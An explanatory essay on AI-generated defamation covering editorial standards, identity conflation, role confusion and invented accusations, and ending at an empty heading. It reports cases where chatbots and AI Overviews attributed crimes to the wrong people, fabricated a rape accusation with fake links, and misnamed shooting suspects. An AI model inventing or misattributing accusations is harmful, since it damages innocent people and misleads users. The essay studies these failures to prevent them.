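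A model answering from its training alone has no source to consult, so under Wikipedia's standard it could write nothing contentious about any living person, not even that a former president was convicted of a crime, which thousands of newspapers reported. That would be far too strict as a general rule for chatbots, but it is a good standard for private people, about whom models invent so much. A model with web access can meet it by finding a source before it writes.

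Under Wikipedia's rule for public figures, an allegation belongs in the article if it is relevant, noteworthy and documented by several reliable sources, even if the subject dislikes it. Editors must call it an allegation and include the subject's denial if there is one.

For everybody else, the policy starts from the presumption of innocence. Editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that a person committed a crime, or was accused of one, unless a court has convicted them. This applies to every article, not only biographies. Between the charges in 2014 and the verdict, Wikipedia would probably not have mentioned X's case. After the verdict, an editor with good sources could include the conviction for falsifying safety records but would still have a strong reason to leave out the fraud charge.

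Wikipedia also discourages biographies of people whom reliable sources cover only in connection with a single event, if they otherwise keep a low profile and either the event or their part in it was minor. Editors write about the event instead. A chatbot can't do quite the same, because the user has asked about the person, but it can limit its answer to the event and the person's part in it, without adding details of the person's employer, relatives or neighbourhood from other pages.

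Under Wikipedia's policy, articles about living people should have a tone "avoiding both understatement and overstatement", so unlike most of the companies' rules, the policy covers both defamation and whitewashing. It also depends on readers, including the article's subject, to find and remove errors. They can do this because everyone sees the same article and can check its history of changes, whereas a chatbot's answers are private.

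### What journalists do before they name someone

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, last thoroughly revised its code of ethics in 2014. Under the code, reporters should consider the implications of identifying suspects before they face charges, and balance a suspect's right to a fair trial against the public's right to know. They should also diligently seek a response from anyone they accuse of wrongdoing, and update and correct their work throughout the life of a story.

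Europeans are generally more reluctant to name suspects. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about it until they are charged. Germany's press code allows newspapers to name suspects only if the public's interest outweighs the suspect's. Under the code, a newspaper that has reported a conviction still open to appeal should also report a later acquittal, unless this would go against the person's interests. The same applies when prosecutors drop an investigation.

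The Associated Press, an American news agency, went further in 2021. It stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes, because it rarely covers what happens after the arrest and the name stays online indefinitely. This should concern AI developers, because models learn from decades of such stories. Newspapers report arrests far more often than dropped charges, so a model that repeats its training data will tend to make people look guiltier than they are.

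Chatbots can't easily copy the practice of asking the accused for a reply. Reporters do this partly to be fair and partly to find things out. A reporter who phones X about the fraud charge will quickly learn that the jury acquitted X, but a chatbot can only look for a denial that X has already published. An AI agent with an email account could write to X, but this would reveal that someone was asking, which could endanger a user who is checking whether an ex-partner has a record of violence.

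Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified person to review journalism that its customers generate automatically for publication, but nobody could review every answer in millions of private conversations before the user sees it. A second model could check each damaging claim against its source, though it might miss the same errors as the first.

Newspapers and chatbots each have an advantage in keeping a story up to date. A newspaper can add the verdict to its original report, while a chatbot will probably never correct an answer it gave last month. But a chatbot that searches the web generates a new answer each time, so it can include yesterday's acquittal even if the old newspaper report still ends with the arrest.

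### When the user supplies the accusation

Users often supply the facts themselves and want help with the writing. Wikipedia's policy is no use in these cases because it rules out anything unpublished, and a customer's account of a leaking roof is worth hearing even if no newspaper has covered it.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed models to translate, summarise or polish text that the user had pasted in, even if they would otherwise have had to withhold it. They could use only that text, without adding anything objectionable or filling in missing parts. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the text, so reworking it does little further harm.

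This reasoning works better for secrets than for accusations. Correcting the spelling in a dangerous recipe doesn't make it more dangerous, but a model that rewrites an angry, rambling accusation against X as calm, well-organised prose may make it much more dangerous, because more people will believe it. The ban on filling in missing parts is therefore the most useful part of the rule, because the user is responsible for what they saw and the model should be responsible for everything it adds.

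A model also shouldn't accept everything the user believes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

#### A complaint letter

If a homeowner wants to complain that X took a deposit and never came back, the model should help. It can put the events in order, state what the homeowner wants and keep the tone firm. A letter sent only to X does not legally count as publication, and many legal systems protect honest complaints to a regulator.

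The model should ask for dates, amounts and documents, and ask who will receive the letter. If the homeowner wants to call X a convicted fraudster, it should point out that the jury acquitted X of fraud and suggest mentioning X's actual conviction instead, if relevant. It should decline to invent other victims or to threaten X with consequences the homeowner cannot bring about.

OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, discusses a similar case in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that risk, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. A homeowner who has considered the risk and still wants a harsh letter should get one.

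#### A negative review

Reviews are public and stay up for years, so the wording deserves more care. A model can write a scathing review from what the customer experienced, such as "X left my roof leaking and did not answer six calls." This will probably also convince readers better than "X is a thief," which could be a statement of fact that the customer can't prove.

The model should ask what happened and, unless it is already clear, whether the user was a customer. It should decline to write a review of a job that never took place, or ten reviews in the voices of ten customers. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones.

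#### An exposé based on tips

Suppose the user is a blogger who did not see any wrongdoing but has heard from two of X's former employees that X bribes building inspectors. Adding "allegedly" is not enough to protect the blogger from liability, because in both American and English law someone who repeats a defamatory accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it.

A model can still separate what each source saw from what each only heard, list the records that would confirm or disprove the story, and write to X with specific questions and a deadline for reply. It should ask whether the two employees are independent of each other, whether either has a grudge, and what documents exist. It can then draft a story that attributes each claim, leaves space for X's response, and marks what still needs proof.

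The model should decline to state as fact that X bribed inspectors, invent a quotation, or strengthen the story with half-remembered accusations from its training. If the blogger intends to publish without contacting X, the model should object and explain why. It is harder to say whether the model should then refuse, because reporters sometimes have good reasons not to warn a subject, such as a risk that the subject will destroy evidence or hurt a source.

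#### Satire about a politician

Satire is full of false statements that readers are not supposed to believe. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that a public figure could not recover damages for emotional distress over a parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. OpenAI's 2025 Spec discouraged gratuitous abuse of individuals but let users ask for it explicitly, and it allowed political content for a general audience.

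A model can write a satirical story in which the mayor declares the city's potholes a protected wetland, usually without asking anything first. It should decline to write a sober news report with made-up claims that police have charged the mayor with taking $40,000 from a paving company, including a case number and a quotation from the prosecutor. It should decline even if the request calls the report satire, because that label will be lost as soon as someone posts a screenshot. A good model would offer to make the story more absurd, which is safer and usually funnier.

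### Where the rules conflict

Wikipedia and newspapers treat private people awaiting trial differently. Suppose prosecutors have charged X, the trial is months away, and a homeowner asks a chatbot whether X has ever been in trouble with the law. The local newspaper has already printed the charge, but a Wikipedia editor would probably leave it out.

The best argument for leaving out the charge is that X may be innocent, has had no chance to answer, and could lose a business over a charge that prosecutors later drop. A popular chatbot could also repeat it to every potential customer. But the homeowner has asked directly, is about to hand over a deposit, and will reasonably assume there is no charge if the chatbot doesn't mention one. Wikipedia can leave X out because hardly anybody takes the lack of an article about a builder as a sign of good character. The case for mentioning the charge is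 stronger here, as long as a reliable newspaper has reported it and the chatbot makes clear that nobody has proved it. That case is much weaker if the user only asked who X is.

Reporters treat court records as some of the best evidence, but Wikipedia tells its editors not to use trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about living people. Records are easy to misread or attach to the wrong person of the same name, and an editor who searches them can build a case against someone no journalist thought worth covering. But newspapers get verdicts wrong, and the court's own record is the most authoritative source on a verdict. Once a reliable source has discussed a record, Wikipedia lets editors use the record to add to that source. A similar rule would suit chatbots well. A model could consult the court file to get the verdict right in a case the press has covered, without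 searching court files for accusations nobody has reported.

In the companies' rules, the interests of the user also conflict with those of the person described. OpenAI says in its 2025 Spec that it wants to maximise users' freedom, and the case for this is strong when the user is making an accusation. Tenants, employees and victims of crime often have less money and education than the people they complain about, and a model that required proof before helping would leave them worse off than a landlord with a lawyer. The case for protecting the accused person is that the model gets only one side of the story and can't tell an honest complaint from a grudge. Limiting the model to the user's own first-hand account solves most of this problem. It does not protect the accused person from a user who lies well, but that user could write the same accusation in a word processor.

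Good rules only help if models can follow them, and exceptions make this much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with policies of about 20 rules each, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies also used made-up concepts.

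In one of their examples, a user is compiling a named person's social media posts under pressure from an editor to meet a deadline. Because of the deadline, an exception replaces the ordinary rule, and the chatbot must tell the user to stop until a lawyer has approved the project, but it doesn't.

Exact matching is a harsh measure, since missing one rule out of 20 counts as failure, and newer models than GPT-5.5 may well do better. The models were also judging finished conversations rather than writing answers. But Wikipedia's rule on crime has this kind of structure. Editors should leave out an accusation unless either a court has convicted the person, or the person is a public figure and several reliable sources have covered the accusation. A developer who copies the policy into a model's instructions can't assume that the model will apply it correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that models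 did better when the policy had a clearer structure, so it would probably help to have the model determine whether the person is a public figure, and whether a court has convicted them, before it starts to write.

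## Step 1: make sure it is the right person

A model can't determine whether a court convicted X until it has identified which X the user means. It can attach a real crime to the wrong person in two ways. In conflation, it merges facts about two or more people, usually with similar names, into one description. In role confusion, it names the right person but misstates their role in the crime, for example by calling a witness the offender.

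Both errors are harder to spot than pure invention, because a user who searches for the crime will find real reports of it. They also need different checks, because a model that has confirmed X's age, occupation and home town can still confuse X with someone X testified against.

### Two people, one name

Jeffery Battle, of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer. According to *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024), he alleges that the search engine Bing and the chatbot Copilot conflate him with a man of a similar name "who is a convicted terrorist". He brought seven claims, including libel, negligence and product liability, and asked for damages and an injunction.

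In October 2024, Judge Griggsby ordered Battle to arbitrate his dispute with Microsoft, without deciding whether the company had defamed him. She also paused the lawsuit and denied his request for an injunction as moot. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and Microsoft's terms require that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decide almost any dispute about its services, including Bing and Copilot.

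Battle objected that Microsoft was relying on an agreement it introduced after he sued. The dates partly support him, since Microsoft's evidence showed that he clicked to accept the latest terms on October 12, 2023, three months into the lawsuit. But the judge found no evidence of fraud and held that he had agreed to Microsoft's terms both when he opened the account and when Microsoft updated them.

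Battle sued over how he was described, but he lost his hearing before a judge because he was also a Microsoft customer, which is an odd reason for a defamation claim to leave court. Somebody who had never used a Microsoft product would presumably not have had this problem. Many potential plaintiffs will have accepted a company's terms before they have anything to sue about, because they find the error by using its chatbot.

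The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an AI Overview had confused him with someone else when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with it in December 2025. The First Nation believed the overview's false description of him as a sex offender and cancelled a concert he was due to play on December 19. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that the overview falsely attributed to him several convictions, including for sexual assault and internet luring, and a listing on the national sex offender registry.

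MacIsaac said he later learned that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin writes in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* that the other man is from Newfoundland. The First Nation apologised publicly. A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews change frequently and that the company learns from cases where they "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

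In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that he argued that the overview was defectively designed and that Google should be no less liable for its software's statements than for a human spokesperson's. His complaint also alleged that Google had neither apologised nor admitted the statements were untrue.

MacIsaac's suit could have tested the law much better than the Walters case, in which the only reader disbelieved ChatGPT and told nobody. MacIsaac could name a reader who believed the falsehood and cancelled a concert because of it. But he ended the suit on July 29, 2026, before any court tested his claims. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice gave no reason and that neither side responded to questions.

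In the press coverage, the two men had only a surname and a region in common. That is very weak evidence that they are the same person, because surnames cluster by region.

### How true facts make a false biography

Checking a description one fact at a time can miss a conflation completely. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, demonstrated this with FActScore, a measure of accuracy that other researchers had published the year before. FActScore breaks a description into short statements, called atomic facts, and reports the share of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports:

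$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here *y* is the description, *A<sub>y</sub>* is its list of atomic facts, and *C* is the source. The expression in square brackets equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not.

Because *C* is the whole of Wikipedia, a statement about John Hemming passes if it is true of any John Hemming. One model began a biography by describing the British historian and explorer John Hemming, born in 1935, who is known for his work on the Incas and the peoples of the Amazon. It then gave him a second John Hemming's schooling at Clapham Grammar School and a third John Hemming's physics degree from Oxford. The biography's FActScore was 100% because every statement was true of some John Hemming.

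Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they were about the same individual. The next step is to find the real person who best matches each group, and to check the group's facts against that person's page alone:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}[\,C_i^{*} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

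*A<sub>y,i</sub>* is the *i*th group of facts, and *C<sub>i</sub>\** is the page about the person who best matches it. The Hemming biography reads as if it describes one man, so all its facts form one group, and the historian is the best match. His page does not support the claims about the school or the degree, so the score falls to 71%. If the biography had contained 14 facts, FActScore would have counted all 14 as supported, and D-FActScore would have counted 10.

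To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They called the collection AmbigBio. For each name they retrieved five passages of 100 words, which covered about two of the namesakes on average, and asked five models to write an accurate biography from those passages, with citations. The models had help that they would often lack on the open web, because each passage came with its Wikipedia title, and some titles distinguish namesakes, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Three human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

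| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per answer. Llama's answers nearly always read like one person's biography, but used facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences from the passages well, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at distinguishing the people they described. A version of Llama more than five times as large did only slightly better on an automated form of the test. ChatGPT did best, mostly by writing a separate biography for each person with the same name.

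These models are from 2023, so their scores are out of date. But models tested in 2026 still mistook one scientist for another because of the fields, institutions and roles connected with each.

D-FActScore would also need changes before a developer could rely on it for accusations. It treats every fact as equally important, so a biography of X with 19 correct facts and a namesake's arson conviction would score 95%. It also doesn't measure whether the biography is about the person the user had in mind, so an accurate biography of the wrong John Hemming would score 100%. This is a real possibility, because when models wrote about only one of several namesakes in the passages, they chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in only 45% to 55% of cases.

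Citations do not solve the problem either, because a conflated biography can cite a genuine page, correctly, for every sentence.

### The right person in the wrong role

James Keene was once convicted of a crime himself and is also known for his part in another man's case. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the facts as set out by Judge Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois. In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work in prison as an FBI informant and help gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was eventually convicted of kidnapping. Keene had his own conviction expunged (removed from his record) and wrote a memoir that Apple TV adapted as the series *Black Bird*.

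Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025. According to his complaint, three of them falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole. One of the three stated that the sentence was for "the murders of three women", and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. The fourth overview stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Three of the searches that produced these answers were for his net worth and one was for whether he was still alive, so they were not leading questions.

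Nobody has established how the alleged error arose, but the software most likely confused the informant with the suspect. Any full account of Keene's life has to discuss a suspected serial killer, missing or murdered women, and prison, so an accurate page about him can contain all the words needed for the false version. Matching Keene's age or occupation would not have prevented this kind of mix-up.

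Keene says he complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, and again after June 27, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. If so, the last overview appeared about four weeks after his second complaint. The timing matters because Keene is a public figure for the purposes of this case and so has to prove actual malice.

#### The September ruling

On September 14, 2026, Durkin allowed the suit to continue over the three statements about a life sentence, but not over the statement about drug trafficking, which is close to the crime Keene admitted. He put off the argument about Google's disclaimer because the two sides disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared.

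Google also argued that users could easily have checked the overviews against the Wikipedia article they cited. Keene alleges that the article contained none of the false statements, so anyone who opened it would have found the contradiction. Durkin replied that many ordinary users would have no reason to open it, because a citation suggests that the overview summarises facts from the cited page and that further research is unnecessary.

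Google also relied on the Walters case, but Durkin found the context completely different. Riehl had asked a chatbot to summarise a document and had seen repeated signs that the result was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine is looking for a fact.

The court decided only that Keene's complaint was good enough to proceed. But he seems better placed than Starbuck to prove publication, because he says family members, friends and acquaintances saw two of the overviews.

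#### The October complaint

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny, it alleges that the false claim about a life sentence in Butner appeared again on June 15, 2026, about a year after his last complaint to Google. Another overview allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July. On September 27, thirteen days after the ruling, one allegedly described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and the next day another allegedly attributed his ten-year sentence to a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

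Keene says he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons offence, and was never a kingpin. He argues that seventeen months of errors after repeated complaints amount to actual malice. These are allegations, and Google had not responded by mid-October. The complaint gives two figures for how much he wants, at least $2.5 million on the first page and what appears to be $250 million later.

Most of the newer statements contain a different mistake from the one about the life sentence. They correctly identify Keene as the defendant in a drug case but allegedly exaggerate what he did. A model that stopped calling him a murderer could still defame him with these exaggerations, which are easier to believe because he did plead guilty.

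### Checking the name

Before a model attributes a crime to X, at least two details besides the name should match between the report of the crime and what the model knows about X. One is rarely enough. Suppose 50 other people in the country share X's full name, one in 20 of them lives in X's county, and one in 100 is a building contractor, as X is. On average, 2.5 of these namesakes live in the county. If a report says that a man of that name from that county committed arson, and X is no more likely than the others to be an arsonist, the report is probably about someone else. If it also says the arsonist is a building contractor, the expected number of namesakes who fit drops to 0.025, which means there is about a one in 40 chance that such a person exists.

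This calculation assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't. A father and son can share a name, a town and a building firm. Dates of birth and middle names are therefore better evidence than addresses and jobs, and one clear contradiction should outweigh several matches. If the arsonist was 61 in 2014 and X was 35, they are different people, even if both restored old houses on the same street.

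People move, change jobs, and change their names when they marry, so an old report with a different address may still be about X. A model that treats every mismatch as proof of a different person will wrongly clear anyone who has moved since their conviction. A different date of birth usually means the report is about someone else, but a different town is a reason to look for another source.

The model should also take its details about X from the user, or from a page that is certainly about X, and compare them with the details in the report of the crime. If it takes X's age from the arson report and then checks it against the same report, the ages will always match.

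### When several people fit

Users often give only a name, so the model has no other details to match. If the namesakes are well known, the best answer describes them separately. In Chiang and Lee's test, one model did this for two men called Joseph F. Smith, one a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and the other a congressman from Pennsylvania. It gave each man his own paragraph, with enough detail for readers to tell them apart.

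This works less well when one namesake is a criminal and the other is obscure. A user who asks about a builder and reads about an arsonist of the same name may remember only the arson. If the user has already said enough to identify the builder, the model should usually leave the arsonist out. But if the confusion is already public, the model should correct it. For example, if someone asks whether Ashley MacIsaac is a sex offender, the model should say that he is not and that the claim came from articles about another man.

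If the model can't tell which person the user means, it should ask. For example, it could ask a homeowner who is about to pay a deposit, "Do you know roughly how old he is, or which town he works in?" The homeowner will probably know at least one of these and can answer in a few seconds. The model should ask before it mentions any accusation, because if it mentions an arson conviction and then asks whether this is the right man, it has already made the user suspicious of him.

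If the user doesn't know either, the model can explain that several people share the name and that it can't tell which reports, if any, are about this builder. It can also suggest ways to find out, such as asking the builder for a full name and licence number.

An AI Overview appears as soon as someone searches, so it can't wait for a reply, but it could give namesakes separate entries or let the user choose between them. If it can do neither safely, Google should show the ordinary links without a summary. The user would lose very little, and in MacIsaac's case the First Nation would have seen articles about a man from Newfoundland.

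### Checking the role

Once the model has the right person, it should find the passage that connects that person with the crime and work out who did what, especially whom the court convicted. A name near the word "convicted" may belong to the victim, a witness, a lawyer or the journalist. Headlines are particularly risky because the Smith in "Smith murder trial" could be either the defendant or the victim.

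The model should identify the person's role separately for each case. Keene was the defendant in a drug case and an informant in the investigation of Hall, so a single label would be wrong for one of the two cases. It would help to first list each case, the person's role in it, and the sentence in the source that establishes that role. If no sentence establishes a role, the model should not assign one.

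A developer could also have a second model read the source, without seeing the draft answer, and state what part the person played. If its account differs from the draft, the answer should leave out the accusation until the disagreement is resolved. The second model shouldn't see the draft because reading a finished claim, such as that the person received a life sentence, would make it more likely to agree.

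A fact-by-fact check is better suited to catching role confusion than conflation. "James Keene is serving a life sentence" is false of every James Keene in the story, so a checker that reads the cited page properly should reject it. But a checker that only looks for Keene's name and a life sentence on the same page may well find both and accept the claim.

A newspaper article can name the right person without accusing them of wrongdoing. Suppose a search for X, a contractor, turns up one about a plumber who bribed a building inspector. The article gives X's full name and the right age and town, so it almost certainly refers to the right X. But four paragraphs down, it says that X refused to pay and called the police.

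## Step 2: check that the accusation exists

Once a model has identified the right person, it has to check whether anyone accused that person of what the user describes. Sometimes nobody did, and the accusation exists only in the user's question or the model's own answer.

### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, learned that Gemma, the Google model in Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, had invented an accusation against her. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma told a false story, although nobody had accused her. In the story, set during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper alleged that she had pressed him to get prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Gemma also gave links to news articles.

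Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive that the links led to error pages and unrelated articles, that no such trooper existed, and that her campaign was in 1998.

*U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Google's reply that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface. In a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), the senator objected to what she described as Google's claim that such errors are unavoidable in any language model. She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when given the same question.

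*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. But the proof doesn't mean that a model has to fail on this particular question, and "I don't know of any such accusation" would have been a good answer. Blackburn also alleges that Google's models are biased against conservatives. The two examples in her first letter, herself and Starbuck, are too few to show this without similar questions about Democrats.

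In the best-known early case, from 2023, Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and asked for at least five examples with newspaper quotations. One example was a false claim that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor, of harassment on a class trip to Alaska. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, the trip and the Washington Post article it quoted, and it placed Turley at the wrong university.

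### Why a model invents an accusation

Volokh's request assumed that five examples existed, so a model that could produce only two real ones had to make up three or give fewer than five. The question about Blackburn asked only whether an accusation existed, but the model still made one up, probably because text containing a politician's name and the words "accused of rape" usually goes on to describe an accusation. The invented accusation involved a campaign and a state trooper, which also appear in reports of real American political scandals.

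Models guess most about people who rarely appear in their training text, but Blackburn has been in the news for decades, so this can't be the whole explanation in her case. Newspapers almost never report that somebody has *not* been accused of rape, so even a model trained on thousands of articles about a senator may not have seen one that says there was no accusation.

A model's guesses often change from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A developer could therefore have a model answer several times and drop any accusation whose details change. This check takes little compute, but it won't catch a falsehood that the model repeats each time.

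#### Questions that presuppose guilt

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests how the wording of a request affects whether models challenge false claims. The researchers turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, depending on the model, and 37% to 70% when the wording was most insistent.

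The researchers also read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim. About 12% contained made-up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. The study wasn't specifically about crime, but it suggests that a user who demands "an article exposing X's frauds, with sources" is more likely to get invented sources than one who asks whether X has ever committed fraud.

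Chatbots can accept a false claim even when they can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 test in which six chatbots with live search answered multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports. Four of the chatbots then answered questions in which one fact had been altered. Their accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and they accepted the false fact 20–64% of the time.

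One altered question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and a tempting wrong answer matched the news report's description of the nine people who died. A model can make the same mistake with X if it finds a real report of a fraud and attributes the fraud to X because the user's question did. The altered questions were deliberately tricky and the chatbots are no longer the newest, so these rates are probably higher than users would see today.

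#### Rewards for guessing

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it has to be before it answers, and penalising errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

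$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a jury convicted X of fraud. On an ordinary test, guessing earns 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing loses three points on average. Even 0.9 seems too low for accusations of crime, since a model that was exactly 90% sure each time would be wrong about one person in ten.

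The people who rate a model's answers during training can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### Breaking news

In the first hours after an attack, many people ask who did it, but there may be no reliable record yet. After a gunman killed Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on September 10, 2025, Grok falsely identified the shooter as Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) reports that Grok also called him a registered Democrat based in Utah and credited the identification to outlets including CNN and the New York Times. According to Futurism, the claim came from an account impersonating a Fox television station in Reno.

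PolitiFact reported that authorities had still not named anyone by late afternoon the next day. They had detained and released two people, neither of whom was the shooter, so even an accurate report that police are holding someone doesn't establish who did it.

CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials released a name. It also found an AI Overview that falsely identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the person the FBI was looking for. Google explained this error almost the same way it explained the false claims about Ashley MacIsaac three months later.

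Similar errors followed other attacks. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that after the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, Grok falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries. In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to reveal the agent's face. According to the AI Incident Database's Incident 1334, Grok generated a fictitious face, which spread alongside a false name, and at least two unrelated men were reportedly harassed.

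The best-known audits count false news claims of all kinds, not wrongly named suspects. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on ten false claims at a time. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. A likely reason, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), is that most chatbots had stopped declining questions about news and politics. The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

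These rates probably overstate what ordinary users see, because NewsGuard also uses leading prompts and prompts designed to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though some AI search summaries called for more caution. But many of those stories had been around for months, so reporters had had time to debunk them, which isn't the case for a name that appeared an hour after a shooting.

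Users will ask language models to check rumours. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million requests, all in English, that people made to Grok and Perplexity over about seven months of 2025 to check a claim. It also cites a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). So these tools can help check rumours, but only if there is something to check the rumours against.

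If police, prosecutors or a court have not named a suspect, a model should say so and give the time of the latest report it found. It should not list the names going around online, even with a warning that they are unconfirmed, because the warning does not prevent harm to an innocent person who is named. If the user asks about one of these names, the model should answer that officials have not identified anyone. Once the facts allow it, the model should explicitly clear the person.

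### Why a citation is not proof

Citations make an accusation look as though somebody has checked it. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the ordinary questions right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in only 84.7% of its answers but got 93.7% of those questions right. Across all six chatbots, the researchers found no significant link between citing sources and accuracy, though six is a small sample. They also cite research on medical answers, where the cited sources may not adequately support 30% to 50% of individual statements. The rate for accusations could be quite different, but even 3% to 5% would be far too high.

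Gemma's citations were easy to expose because the links led to error pages or irrelevant articles. It is harder to notice when a model cites a real page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows one way this can happen. Wang and Song gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names, and asked for details such as the person's occupation. The models never used their memory of the celebrity when the text contradicted it. But when the text left out the occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had a made-up name.

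Wang and Song told the models to use only the text. When they also promised a bonus for specific answers, these errors became 12.4 points more common. A one-sentence reminder that the person might just share a celebrity's name eliminated the errors. The test did not cover crimes, but a model could similarly recall an accusation against X from its training data, or make one up, and attribute it to a page about X that never mentions one.

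A page can also support a false claim. After the Bondi Beach attack, Grok said that "Edward Crabtree" had tackled a gunman, but the man who did was Ahmed al Ahmed. Information Age reports that the false name came from an apparently AI-generated news site registered on the day of the attack. Checking that page would not have revealed the error, and such a site could just as easily make up an accusation.

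Articles that correct a false accusation can end up cited as evidence for it. When The Washington Post put Volokh's question to Microsoft's Bing in April 2023, Bing repeated the false claim about Turley and cited, among other sources, Turley's own article explaining that it was false. Many news articles now have Blackburn's name next to the word "rape". All of them are about Gemma's mistake, but a checker that only matches names with crimes would count them as evidence.

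### How to check an accusation

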